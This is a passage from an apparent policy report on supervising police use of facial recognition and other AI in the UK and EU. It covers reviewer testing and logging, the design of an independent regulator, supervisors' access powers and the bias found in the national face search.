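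The right way to test reviewers depends on what happens after they answer. In a queue of stored images, the software can withdraw the planted case as soon as the reviewer saves an answer, before any detective sees it. With a live camera, there may be no time to do that. If the officer in Daniel's van accepted a planted false alert, colleagues could stop a real passer-by within seconds. The force should therefore test that officer with recordings, or with police staff who have agreed to play the passers-by. For AI-written reports, a trainer could change one "didn't" to "did" in a practice draft and see whether the officer corrects it.

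When reviewers miss a seed, the force should look at the pattern of misses before blaming anyone. If most reviewers miss the same seed, the cause is more likely to be the image, the screen or the time limit than the reviewers. If one reviewer misses many, that person should retrain and pass another test before checking matches that could lead to an arrest. Showing people examples of the tool's failures during training can reduce automation bias, according to research the EDPS cites.

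### What to log for each review

A log that records only "approved, 14:32" shows just that someone pressed a button. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) argues that such a record cannot establish whether a human was able to intervene, because it leaves out whether the person had the authority and enough time to do so. Janssen has planned an experiment to test how much it helps to keep richer records, but has not yet reported results. The point about authority and time holds whatever the results, because nobody can determine either from a log that omits them.

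For each review, the software should save:

- the images, score and other information the reviewer saw, with the threshold and software version
- when the case arrived, when the reviewer opened it and when they answered
- how many other cases were waiting, and how long remained before someone would act
- who the reviewer was, and whether they could reject the output without a superior's permission
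- the reviewer's answer before seeing the score, and any later change
- the reason for the answer, and any other evidence the reviewer opened
- the second reviewer's separate answer, if there was one
- what the tool proposed and what the authority did, both of which AESIA recommends recording
- what later turned out to be true, if anyone found out

The reviewer only has to enter an answer and a reason, because the software can record nearly everything else in the log. Because the log contains pictures of innocent people, the authority should restrict access to it and set a date for deleting it. An outside supervisory body will also need access.

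### Warning signs

Review time is the easiest sign to check. Nobody can carefully compare ten faces in four seconds, so a run of four-second approvals is strong evidence of rubber-stamping. A long review is much weaker evidence of careful checking, because the reviewer may have left the case open while doing something else.

If a reviewer enters "features consistent, match confirmed" in 300 files in a row, they are probably pasting it in. Menus of standard reasons also produce identical entries, even from careful reviewers, so an inspector should check whether the form lets reviewers enter other reasons.

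Two reviewers who never disagree are probably not working separately. The hypothetical reviewers described earlier each accept 95% of true matches. If they work independently, they will disagree on about 9 or 10 of every 100 true matches, and much more often on false ones. They would almost never agree on 100 matches in a row. If they do, the second reviewer can probably see the first's answers, or both are approving everything.

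**Penalties for overriding** an AI's suggestion may be as small as a few extra clicks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions and corrected fewer errors when a correction took more effort. Accepting and rejecting a suggestion should therefore take the same number of steps. In the Home Office's IPIC tool, only rejection requires a reason.

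Pressure from managers is harder to see in a log. Poland used an algorithm from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could change the result, but the EDPS reports that some local managers discouraged or forbade this because they feared scrutiny from above. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent people demands to repay welfare benefits after comparing their tax and benefit records. Staff were supposed to review the demands, but their targets were based on how many they issued, and many demands went out without a proper check.

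Police reviewers could face similar pressure if their force celebrates arrests. In interviews by Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of what was fair. An inspector should ask what happened to the last reviewer who rejected a match that proved correct, and to the last one who accepted a match that proved wrong. If only the first got into trouble, the other reviewers will have learned to accept matches.

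## Setting up an independent supervisory body

An inspector who works for the force can come under the same pressure as its reviewers. For example, if the chief constable has just praised the cameras in public, an inspector who wants a promotion may hesitate to report that officers miss one error in three. Moving the inspector to an outside body removes this pressure only if neither the police nor the ministry responsible for them can use the body's budget or appointments to influence it.

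A law that creates an independent supervisory body has to settle how many organisations share the supervision, which tools and users they cover, who appoints and pays the people in charge, and who those people report to. England and Wales are deciding these questions now, while Scotland and the EU have already answered them in different ways.

### Who supervises the police in England and Wales now

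| Body | Its part in supervising police technology |
|---|---|
| Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner | How police keep and use DNA and fingerprints; the code of practice for surveillance cameras |
| Forensic Science Regulator | The scientific quality of evidence |
| ICO | Personal data, whoever uses it |
| Independent Office for Police Conduct | The complaints system and the most serious misconduct |
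| His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary | How well forces do their work |
| Equality and Human Rights Commission | Discrimination and human rights |

The Home Office's *Options assessment* (2025) calls this arrangement a patchwork and lists other bodies involved, including the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO), which oversees covert surveillance.

None of these bodies clearly covers facial recognition. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Consultation on potential new blueprint and legal framework for England and Wales* (2025) points out that the English commissioner's biometrics role does not extend to faces, the biometric that police use most. The current English commissioner, William Webster, has said that people in the field are confused about the scope of his job, according to Biometric Update's *UK BSCC notes police biometrics procurement issues, welcomes centralization*.

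Suppose Daniel wants to complain about being stopped outside the railway station. He could complain to the force about the officers' behaviour, and then perhaps to the police complaints watchdog. He could complain to the ICO about the use of his image. It is much less clear who would tell him whether 55 was a sensible threshold.

### From the consultation to the promised bill

On 4 December 2025 the Home Office proposed a "one stop shop" for supervision, probably built on the roles of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator. The consultation closed on 12 February 2026. It drew 1,261 online submissions and 588 emails, which the Home Office did not treat as representative of public opinion, according to EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026).

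The government responded on 4 November 2026 in the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), which promised a new statutory framework and an independent oversight body. A separate Home Office announcement, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026), gave more detail on what the body would do.

Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, replied on 17 November. He welcomed the plan, but *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026) lists seven questions the government had left open. Several appear in the last column of the table below.

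| Choice | Consultation, December 2025 | Government plan, November 2026 | Still open on 17 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of bodies | One, probably built on two existing roles | One new body that consolidates and expands existing oversight roles | How it will coordinate with other regulators |
| Who must follow the rules | Police, and law enforcement by bodies such as Border Force | Law enforcement and other public bodies, with a separate code for businesses | How anyone will enforce the rules on businesses |
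| Who writes the police code | The new body might publish codes | The government, in consultation with the new body | What goes in the Act and what goes in the code |
| Enforcement | Compliance notices and injunctions among the options | Powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards, with a court injunction in extreme cases | The exact powers of audit and compliance |

Webster also asked how the law would measure necessity and proportionality, who would judge whether a particular technology works and is acceptable, how national standards would emerge, and whether the body would have enough money.

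The framework is supposed to become law through the Police Reform Bill. The government had not introduced the bill by 17 November, so the plan is still only a set of promises. Parliament's Home Affairs Committee is taking evidence on police technology and its governance until 3 February 2027, according to Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition procurement under scrutiny in UK policing inquiry*.

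If the government has to consult the new body on the police code, it cannot finish the code until an Act has created that body. Meanwhile, police are expanding their use of live cameras, with £11 million from the government to triple the number of vans. Big Brother Watch wants the expansion to stop until the safeguards are in place. A less drastic solution would be for the government to draft the code now in consultation with Webster's office, and let the new body revise it later.

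### Who should write the rules

The government chose to write the police code itself, against Webster's advice. In his formal response, *Home Office Consultation*, he said that an independent regulator should own and update the codes. The ICO, in *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework*, preferred to leave them to the Secretary of State, with Parliament's approval. It reasoned that a code may have to reconcile conflicting legal duties, and that whoever is responsible for the policy should approve the result.

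The ICO is partly right, since voters can remove a government but not a regulator. But the home secretary is responsible for cutting crime and has publicly called facial recognition the biggest breakthrough since DNA matching. Parliament could let the minister write the code and require the new body to publish its advice on every draft. Members of Parliament would then know, before they voted, which advice the minister had rejected.

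It is also unclear how much legal force the code will have. Big Brother Watch says codes offer little legal accountability when police breach them. The ICO partly confirms this, noting that regulators usually cannot enforce a code directly and have to use their powers under the legislation behind it.

Webster proposed a much stricter model, borrowed from the law on interception. It would be an offence to carry out a specified activity, such as identifying people from biometric data, unless the organisation met the conditions in the Act and the codes. Even without a new offence, Parliament could use the Act to impose the main duties, such as independent testing, approval before deployment and keeping logs. The code could then cover matters that change often, such as thresholds for a particular algorithm.

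### Which tools and organisations to cover

The December proposal covered police forces, the National Crime Agency and law enforcement work by other public bodies. Webster called that list far too narrow. Councils run many of the cameras in public places and share the footage with police, who also get pictures from shops and household doorbells. If only the police have to follow strict rules, a shop could run an unreliable system and hand its matches to officers.

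Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, took the opposite view and advised against extending the police codes to shops. The government has chosen a middle course, with two codes that are meant to be consistent. A voluntary private-sector code would mainly restrain shops that were already careful. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches AI and society, wants that code to be mandatory, according to Biometric Update's *Ada Lovelace Institute wants UK to make retail facial recognition code mandatory*.

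The definition of the tools may matter more than the list of users. The consultation covered biometrics, software that infers emotions or intentions from how people move, and software that recognises objects such as bags and vehicles. These categories exclude the Home Office's IPIC tool, software that drafts police reports, and risk scores like HART's, which are calculated from custody records. A body with this remit could examine the match that led officers to Daniel but not the score that determined whether he got a place on a rehabilitation programme.

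Webster suggested wording that could close the gap. His list of activities the law might regulate included a law enforcement body's automated processing of data about a person. That would cover risk scores and probably IPIC, but also payroll systems. A narrower version could apply only to automated processing that influences a decision about a suspect, victim, witness, traveller or migrant.

The new body would need Parliament's permission to supervise future technologies. Webster's November statement says it is essential that Parliament can add them later. In Scotland, ministers can update the legal definition of biometric data without a new Act, which is quicker but gives the government a say in what its supervisor may examine.

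### What the body would approve, and whom it needs to employ

Webster's plan sorts uses into three levels of risk. For a low-risk use, an organisation would have to follow the code and accept audits. For a medium-risk use, it would also have to tell the regulator about the scientific evidence that the technology works. For a high-risk use, the regulator would check before and during use that the technology had been properly evaluated and that its use complied with the law.

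He wanted the regulator to rule on types of technology rather than individual systems. It might therefore approve live facial recognition at crime hotspots once, with conditions, and leave decisions about each deployment to the police. Statewatch wants an independent body to be able to approve or refuse every request to use live facial recognition.

The second approach costs more, but perhaps less than people expect. Suppose that all 43 forces in England and Wales each planned two live deployments a week, and that a careful decision took two hours. The body would spend about 8,900 hours a year on 4,472 applications. At the 140 working hours a month assumed earlier for reviewers, it would need between five and six full-time staff. The Home Office puts the full cost of an experienced civil servant at about £100,000 a year, so the approvals would cost roughly £600,000 a year. Judges would cost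 more, and the body would also need someone on call at night for a case like Amira's.

The supervisory body needs lawyers and people who know police work to approve applications. For its other duties, it needs people who know how to test an algorithm, how to design seeded tests, and how people behave in a busy control room. It also needs someone who knows enough statistics to see that ten false alerts cannot prove or disprove a racial bias.

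The regulator does not have to employ everyone it needs. Webster suggests that it could license trusted outside laboratories to evaluate systems, which would also reduce reliance on vendors' own tests. He would add an advisory panel with members from the communities that police cameras affect most, and an anonymous reporting line like the one the Forensic Science Regulator already runs. Anonymity matters because an officer who knows that colleagues approve matches in four seconds is unlikely to report it under her own name.

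### One regulator or several

The argument for a single body is that it would give forces one set of instructions and the public one place to complain, and that its staff would become experts. Webster has also watched recent live deployments and found that practice differs between forces, which a national regulator could correct.

The ICO does not object to merging the Biometrics Commissioner and the Forensic Science Regulator, but it assumes its own role will continue. Data protection law applies to every use of personal information, including uses by technologies the new Act does not mention. The ICO warns that two regulators with power over the same camera could reach contradictory decisions. It wants a legal right to be consulted, and written agreements on who does what.

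The EU's adequacy decisions let personal data flow to the UK because the EU considers British data protection good enough. If the UK reduced the ICO's oversight of police, the EU might withdraw those decisions, which would make it harder for British police to exchange information with EU forces. This is a strong reason to keep the ICO's powers, but not a reason to avoid adding a second regulator.

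The ICO was slow to learn of the bias in the national face search, which weakens the case for making it the main supervisor. A specialist body might have asked for the test results sooner, but without the right to demand them, it could have known just as little.

Sampson, a former commissioner, doubts that facial recognition needs its own regulator. In *Why the latest consultation on UK police biometrics watchdog leaves too many*, he argues that police already have a regulator and a code for the scientific methods they use to investigate crime, and that these should cover facial recognition. He also asks why the government wants a separate regulator if its other reforms will make police answer to mayors and councils.

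His first argument works well for retrospective searches, where the main question is whether the match is reliable. It works less well for live cameras, because a forensic scientist can say how often the system makes a mistake, but not whether the hope of catching a burglar justifies scanning 11,000 people.

England and Wales will probably end up with at least two regulators. Webster wants the new body to have "regulatory primacy" in law enforcement, but the ICO is unlikely to accept that the new body's decisions override its own. The Act could avoid much of this conflict by making the new body the single place for complaints, requiring it to pass on data protection issues within a fixed time, and having the two regulators investigate jointly when a case involves both of them.

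### Scotland's commissioner

Scotland has had a separate Biometrics Commissioner since 2021. The Scottish Parliament nominates the commissioner, and the monarch appoints them. Parliament funds the office, which reports only to Parliament, so no minister can punish the commissioner for a critical report by cutting the office's budget or declining to renew the appointment.

The commissioner maintains a statutory code based on 12 principles. The code covers DNA, fingerprints, images and recordings, a broader range than in England and Wales. People who think police have broken the code in handling their data can complain to the commissioner, who can investigate.

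The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's statement that the model works "exceptionally well" is weak evidence, because he is describing his own office. The arrangements for appointment and funding are easier to judge, and they are clearly better protected than those in England. The commissioner's remit is limited to named policing bodies that handle biometric data under Scots law. This appears to exclude immigration officers at Edinburgh airport, who work under UK law.

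### Supervisors under the AI Act

The EU mostly gave supervision to existing regulators. Under Article 74(8) of the AI Act, each member state must choose a supervisor for high-risk AI in law enforcement, migration, border control and the courts. This can be its data protection authority or another body that meets the Law Enforcement Directive's conditions for such an authority.

Those conditions, set out in Articles 41 to 44 of the directive, include complete independence, so a government cannot give the work to an office in its interior ministry. The authority must also have enough money and staff, a separate public budget, and members who serve terms of at least four years. It must choose its own staff, and the state can dismiss its members only for serious misconduct or because they no longer meet the requirements of the job.

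Under Article 74(9), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) supervises the EU's own agencies, including Europol and the border agency Frontex. According to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*, the EDPS can fine them under certain conditions.

EU and national authorities share responsibility for supervising some border decisions. Ji-yeon's application went first to the ETIAS Central Unit at Frontex and then to Spain's National Unit. If AI produced a faulty hit, the EDPS would supervise the first check and a Spanish authority the second. The two supervisors would need to share what they found, or each might conclude that the unit supervised by the other had caused the error.

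Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were slow. By April 2026 the European Commission had listed single points of contact for only eight of the 27 countries: Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain. The choices of Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain still awaited final adoption.

The list is a poor guide to who supervises police and border AI. A country can appoint several authorities and name one as its contact, so a blank entry does not prove that nobody supervises police AI. A country with a contact may also lack a suitable supervisor for police AI. Ireland's contact is its enterprise minister, Latvia's is a consumer protection agency and Italy's is the national cybersecurity agency. Only Luxembourg's is a data protection authority. A minister could hardly meet the independence conditions in Article 74(8), so Ireland needs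 a different authority to supervise police AI.

The list also gives no budgets or staff numbers, so it cannot show whether any of the authorities has the resources to do the work. Because the high-risk rules have been delayed, countries have until December 2027 to hire people to supervise them. But the restrictions on live facial recognition have applied since February 2025, and a country that has not chosen a police supervisor has nobody to enforce them under the Act.

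Using a data protection authority saves time, because it already has legal independence and knows how to investigate the state. But its staff may know more about when police can lawfully keep a photograph than about whether a reviewer can spot a wrong match. The EU has made data protection authorities the default choice for this work, while England plans to give it to a specialist body. It is too early to say which will do better.

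### Local boards

National regulators cannot easily judge whether people in a particular city want cameras in their high street. Local boards can consider that question, although their powers vary widely.

In England's West Midlands, the police force and the elected police and crime commissioner set up a data ethics committee in 2019. It reviews the force's data projects and publishes its advice, which the chief constable can reject. In 2020 the committee declined to support further work on the existing version of a tool for predicting gun and knife violence. The developers had found a coding error that made the tool far less accurate than they had thought.

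The committee deserves only part of the credit for stopping the tool, because it did not discover the error. It did make the developers explain the problem to outsiders, and it left a public record of the answer. A chief constable could still have gone ahead with the tool, but only against published advice.

Oakland, California, gives residents more control. Under a 2018 ordinance, city departments that want a surveillance technology must first submit a written policy and an impact report to the Privacy Advisory Commission, whose members the mayor and city council choose. The commission makes a recommendation, and the elected council then decides in public. In 2019 the council banned city departments, including the police, from using facial recognition.

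An elected council can refuse a technology just because residents do not want it, even if it works perfectly, which a technical regulator usually cannot do. The council can also approve a technology that its own advisers oppose. Local bodies have no authority over national agencies, so Oakland's ban on facial recognition does not bind an ICE officer using Mobile Fortify. Local approval can therefore supplement, but not replace, a national supervisor that has technical staff.

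### Testing whether the body is independent

Almost every law of this kind calls the supervisor independent. The practical arrangements show how far that is true, and anyone can check them.

The Home Office estimates that the new body would cost between £2.2 million and £7 million a year. The upper estimate is based on the cost of the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's Office (IPCO). The lower estimate is the combined cost of the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner (£650,000) and the Forensic Science Regulator (£1.55 million). It would pay only for the work those two offices already do, leaving nothing for supervising facial recognition.

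The government is spending far more on the technology than on the regulator. Its plans include over £26 million for a national facial recognition system and £11.6 million for live facial recognition, according to Biometric Update. The comparison is rough because these are project costs and the regulator's budget is annual. If the Home Office pays for both the cameras and the regulator, it could cut the regulator's budget in response to a critical report. A budget approved by Parliament for several years would offer more protection.

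**Appointment and term.** The home secretary appoints the present commissioner. Webster, who holds the post, has stepped back from his university job for two years to do it, according to Biometric Update's *UK biometrics commissioner warns facial recognition oversight plans lack detail*. He has publicly questioned the government's plan, and there is no sign that the arrangement has made him timid. But a commissioner who hopes for a second term has a reason to be careful about criticising the government in the last months of the first. Two years is also half the minimum term that EU law sets for data protection supervisors. A non-renewable term of six or seven years would remove the incentive to seek reappointment.

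Webster wants the regulator to report directly to Parliament, but through an annual report to the home secretary, as he does now. A minister who receives the report first could delay publication until after an awkward debate. The Act should let the regulator publish on a date it chooses, or give the minister a short deadline for publishing it.

**Security clearance.** The commissioner reviews police decisions to keep a person's DNA or fingerprints on national security grounds. This requires access to highly secret intelligence, so the security services have to vet anyone who takes the job. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner suggests giving these reviews to IPCO, which already handles secret material. The security services would then have no part in choosing who supervises ordinary police cameras. Webster expects the new body to take on the reviews instead. If it does, the law could assign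 them to a deputy with the necessary clearance, so that the head of the body would not need it.

The body should hire its own staff, because an official on loan from the Home Office will eventually go back there. People who have worked for the police know where to look for problems, but the body should keep former officers away from cases about their old force. It also needs a rule on which jobs its head can take after leaving. Biometric Update reports that Sampson became a non-executive director of Facewatch, which supplies facial recognition to shops, after leaving the commissioner's post. He did so openly, but if the new body helps to enforce the code for shops, its head will be regulating possible future employers.

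**Cover for a vacant post**

English law lets only the Biometrics Commissioner decide certain police applications, such as requests to keep the DNA of someone arrested for a serious offence but never charged. When the post stood empty for a long time, nobody else could decide these applications, and Webster says a considerable backlog built up. He links timely decisions to not keeping people's biometrics unnecessarily.

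A short vacancy in the commissioner's post can create a backlog that takes much longer to clear. If police make ten applications a month and the post is vacant for six months, 60 applications will be waiting. A new commissioner who can decide 15 a month will need ten of those decisions to keep up with new applications. That leaves five a month for the backlog, which will take a year to clear.

Because the government appoints the commissioner, it can get rid of a troublesome regulator without a dismissal by leaving the post vacant when the term ends. Webster therefore wants the law to let others carry out the regulator's functions while the post is vacant, as deputies already can for the Investigatory Powers Commissioner and the Information Commissioner. The Act could also keep the outgoing head in office until a successor takes over.

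Having someone available to make decisions would matter even more if the body approved live deployments. An application to keep someone's DNA can wait a month, though it should not have to. If police start using a camera to look for a missing child at 17:50 on a Friday, they need someone with the legal power to answer their request that weekend.

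## Giving supervisors the power to see and test the system

An independent supervisor can act only on what it knows. The Home Office had evidence of racial bias in the UK's national face search for about 20 months before the ICO heard of it. The ICO already had legal powers to demand documents, but nobody had told it there was evidence to ask for.

### The bias in the national face search

Every UK police force can compare a picture with about 19 million custody photographs on the Police National Database. The Home Office asked the National Physical Laboratory to test the search software, and published the results on 4 December 2025. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the software returned the right person in over 99% of searches for people who were in the database.

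The bias appeared when the person was not in the database, so the software should have returned nobody. The false positive identification rate is the share of such searches that return somebody anyway. A press report in the AI Incident Database adds separate rates for black men and women to the three given earlier, all measured at a low threshold:

| Person in the picture | False positive rate | Wrong results per 10,000 searches |
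|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 |
| Asian | 4.0% | 400 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 |
| Black men only | 0.4% | 40 |
| Black women only | 9.9% | 990 |

The overall rate for black people combines rates for men and women that differ 25-fold. A wrong result does not automatically lead to a wrongful arrest, because an operator and an investigator are both supposed to compare the faces. The Home Office also says that the bias arises only "in a limited set of circumstances". Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council (NPCC), which coordinates the forces, refused to say what threshold police use, so outsiders cannot check how limited those circumstances are.

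They also report that the NPCC raised the threshold after learning of the bias in September 2024. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned any candidate fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the NPCC reversed the change.

The forces had reason to be concerned, because 42 of every 100 searches no longer produced a candidate, and some of the lost candidates were probably the offenders. But the two percentages do not show how many. The higher threshold hindered police very little if 40 of the 42 were innocent lookalikes, but a great deal if 30 were offenders. Someone needed to sample the lost results and find out how those cases had ended. An outside supervisor could have insisted on that, or suggested keeping the low threshold only for murder and other very serious crimes.

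### Which power would have brought it out earlier

The policing minister, Sarah Jones (2026), in *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, gave several of the dates below.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Winter 2023 | The Home Office commissions the test |
| March 2024 | The Home Office receives the first findings |
| September 2024 | Police chiefs learn of the bias |
| October 2024 | Ministers learn of it |
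| Autumn 2024 | The NPCC raises the threshold and lowers it again |
| April 2025 | The Home Office receives the final report |
| Late November 2025 | The ICO learns of the bias |
| 4 December 2025 | The Home Office publishes the report |

Police made about 250,000 searches in 2024, so they probably made more than 400,000 between the first findings and the day the ICO found out.

A power to demand documents would have helped only if the ICO had thought to ask for every accuracy test of every police algorithm, which it could have done and perhaps should have. The law could instead require the Home Office to send its supervisor all test results, including drafts, within 14 days, so that the supervisor would not need to know what to ask for. Under that rule, the supervisor would have known about the results by April 2024. It might have become suspicious earlier, because Home Office tests in 2022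 had already found more false positives for women than for men.

The Home Office could reply that first findings may be wrong and that it needed time to discuss them with the laboratory. Those concerns justify marking a draft as provisional and letting the supervisor keep it confidential for a while, but they don't justify waiting until after the final report.

A duty to report threshold changes would have been the second-best option. The supervisor would have learned in autumn 2024 that police had raised the threshold, making the search fairer, and then reversed the increase. It would also know the dates of both changes. Wilding and Boffey put the reversal in the month after the increase, but the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, puts both in November 2024, according to Biometric Update's *UK police don’t know how much retrospective facial recognition helps*.

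A power to commission tests would also have exposed the bias, but only if the supervisor had chosen to test this system. Webster, the biometrics commissioner, asked the Home Office to consider how future regulators could receive research promptly. There should be a legal duty to share such research by a deadline, since regular meetings with the ICO had not been enough.

### What a supervisor must be able to obtain

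Supervisors need a register of the AI systems in use, because they cannot inspect a tool they don't know about. The Metropolitan Police made 31,078 face searches of the national database in 2023–24, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search*. Yet Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition* reports that the force's register of information assets does not list that database separately. A register should include trials and give the software version and the person responsible for each tool.

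Impact assessments sometimes uncover a problem before a tool is in use. Merseyside Police found about 300,000 custody photographs overdue for deletion while assessing a face-matching phone app, and has avoided facial recognition because of those photographs, Biometric Update reports. But the force writes the assessment itself, so the supervisor needs the evidence behind it. Essex Police's assessment reported one false match in 383,000 live scans, but that figure does not measure how many people on the watchlist the cameras missed.

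The supervisor also needs the current threshold for every system and a dated record of each change, with the reason for it. In 2024 the MP Dawn Butler pointed out that police can lower a threshold without a judge's approval, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

Supervisors should be able to review logs and choose which entries to read, since a force choosing them could leave out the embarrassing ones. Police already have to audit 1% of their retrospective facial recognition searches. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales audited at least the required number, ten of which audited more. Seven forces had no auditor, two had auditors who could not open the database, and 22 sent incomplete figures or none.

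Complete logs also matter because, as Sampson (2026) argues in *Why biometrics are an urgent agenda item for police oversight boards*, the more police can do with biometrics, the more they will have to assure people about what they are not doing. Even a well-chosen selection of files cannot prove, for example, that no officer has ever looked up a former partner.

A police force should have to report every case in which officers questioned, searched or arrested someone because of a face search match and later found that the match was wrong. According to the NPCC documents, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from national face searches by November 2025, but that is weak evidence that there were none unless forces had to look for such arrests and report them. The government asked HMICFRS to find out whether bias in the searches had harmed anyone, and a year later the inspectors could not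 establish whether it had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

A supervisor needs the test images and the result for each one, not just average scores, to repeat a test at another threshold or look at a group that the first report left out.

**Supplier contracts.** The national database was still running a 2020 version of Cognitec's software, although the company had since updated it several times, according to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*. The contract should show whether it included updates and who had to pay for them.

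Supervisors need to interview staff because a force can have a good policy that its officers do not know. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but in a Home Office survey of 779 users of the national database, about a third were wrong or unsure about this. Interviews should take place without a manager in the room.

Supervisors need the power to enter control rooms without notice, because a force that knows when inspectors are coming can put its best reviewers on duty that day. The police already announce most live deployments, so anyone can watch the cameras from the street, but they can't see what happens in the control room.

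### What EU supervisors can see

Article 74(12) of the EU's AI Act, as set out in the European Commission's *Article 74*, gives market surveillance authorities full access to the provider's documentation and to the data sets it used to train, validate and test a high-risk system. The access can be remote, and it must be limited to what is relevant and necessary for the authority's tasks.

Source code is harder to get. Under Article 74(13), the authority must make a reasoned request. It must also need the code to assess whether the system complies with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and must have exhausted the tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient.

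These limits matter less for facial recognition than they may seem to. The laboratory exposed the bias in the UK search by running pictures through it. The source code would probably not have revealed the bias, because a trained model's errors depend mostly on values it learned from data. Code is more useful for checking a fixed formula. Suppose a border authority states in its documents that its risk score does not use nationality, but test applicants who differ only in nationality get different scores. The supervisor would then have good reason to ask for the code.

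Article 74(12) concerns providers, but the police force has the watchlist, the threshold settings and the review log. Article 26(10) partly fills this gap by requiring police to document each use of a retrospective system in the case file, give supervisors the record on request and report annually on their use of such systems. Police can leave out sensitive operational data.

Article 47(1) of the Law Enforcement Directive requires every member state to give its data protection authority effective powers of investigation, including at least access to all the personal data that police are processing and all the information the authority needs for its tasks. This requirement already applies, and it covers simple spreadsheets as well as high-risk AI systems.

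| What the supervisor wants | AI Act | Law Enforcement Directive, Article 47(1) |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test data | Yes, from the provider | Yes, if police or their contractor have it and the supervisor needs it |
| Source code | On the two conditions above | Not mentioned, but arguably "information" |
| Watchlists and review logs | Records of retrospective searches, without sensitive operational data | Yes |
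| Entry without notice | Yes, through EU product law, but its scope is doubtful for police stations | Not mentioned |

Supervisors may lack the power to enter police stations because the AI Act borrows its inspection powers from a 2019 regulation on product safety. That regulation allows unannounced inspections, and the AI Act extends it to deployers. But the regulation's power of entry covers premises used for a "trade, business, craft or profession", which may not include a police control room. National law should expressly cover police and border premises and add a power to interview staff, which Article 47(1) leaves out.

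Article 77 gives equality and human rights bodies access to documents that the Act requires, if they need them for their work. Originally they could ask the provider or the police directly. The Digital Omnibus amended the article in 2026. In its proposal, the Commission sent these requests through the market surveillance authority, which would have to obtain any documents it did not have. A single point of contact is simpler, but an equality body then has to wait for another regulator to act. If the documents are not enough to establish whether someone's rights were breached, the body can ask the authority to organise a test of the system.

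The Act requires police and border authorities to register their high-risk systems, but in a non-public section of the EU database. In these entries, a police force does not have to include the summaries of its impact assessments that other public authorities must give, and a provider can omit the description of the system's data and logic. Only the Commission and the supervisors responsible for police and border AI can see the section, so an equality body could have a right to documents about a system without knowing that the system exists. A country could publish a short list of each tool's name, purpose and user, and leave out the settings.

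Police who discover a serious incident must inform the provider and the supervisor. The definition includes breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so it can cover a wrongful arrest. It is less likely to cover a laboratory finding with no known victim. However, Article 26(5), described earlier, also requires police to report a system that they have reason to think presents a risk, and a force that received results like those of March 2024 would find it hard to argue that there was no risk.

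### What the ICO's audits rested on

The ICO's review of police facial recognition, which it summarised in August 2026, consisted of five audits. One covered South Wales and Gwent jointly, and the others covered Essex, Leicestershire, West Yorkshire and Greater Manchester. Auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected selected records and watched demonstrations, but did not run their own accuracy test.

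The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that forces generally had a documented legal basis and did not use more data than they needed in live deployments. Retrospective searches did worse. According to the ICO's *Facial recognition in policing*, the urgent problems included weak senior oversight, poor records of where images came from and how long forces kept them, and too little checking of accuracy and bias. Biometric Update's *UK ICO finds police facial recognition use mostly compliant with data regulations* reports that the forces accepted 14 of the ICO's 107 recommendations only in part.

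Greater Manchester Police got a "limited" rating for retrospective searches because it had no policy for searching the national database and had not defined who was responsible for what. It made 5,290 such searches in 2023–24.

A good rating can also mislead. In August 2025 the ICO rated retrospective facial recognition in South Wales and Gwent "high", its best grade. According to the ICO's *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025), the audit's scope included whether the technology's design met expectations of fairness. South Wales had searched the national database 1,727 times in 2023–24, and the Home Office had known about the bias for 17 months. The rating covered procedures for all retrospective searches, and the ICO warned that its assessment might not be comprehensive. Still, the case shows that paperwork and interviews can reveal little about an algorithm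 if nobody gives auditors the test results.

The ICO can compel an audit under section 146 of the Data Protection Act 2018, but it audited the forces by agreement under section 129. It could also have asked for more than it did, so not all of the review's weaknesses come from the law. Cooperation has advantages, since an officer who does not fear punishment may be more open about a problem. Before its audit, Essex Police had paused its live cameras over possible bias.

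Voluntary audits work less well when a force has something to hide, because it can decline or argue for a narrower scope. A supervisor should be able to request an audit first and then compel one, without having to prove that anything is wrong. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, the ICO can also require an organisation to commission a report from an approved expert, and can compel people to attend interviews when it suspects a breach.

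The final audit, of the Metropolitan Police, followed in November 2026. The ICO made 29 recommendations, 18 of them about retrospective searches, including all three it marked urgent. It could not confirm that investigators were following the rules on how long to keep the pictures they searched with. It still rated both technologies "reasonable", so the rating alone does not show the problems behind the recommendations.

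### Testing the tool and the people who use it

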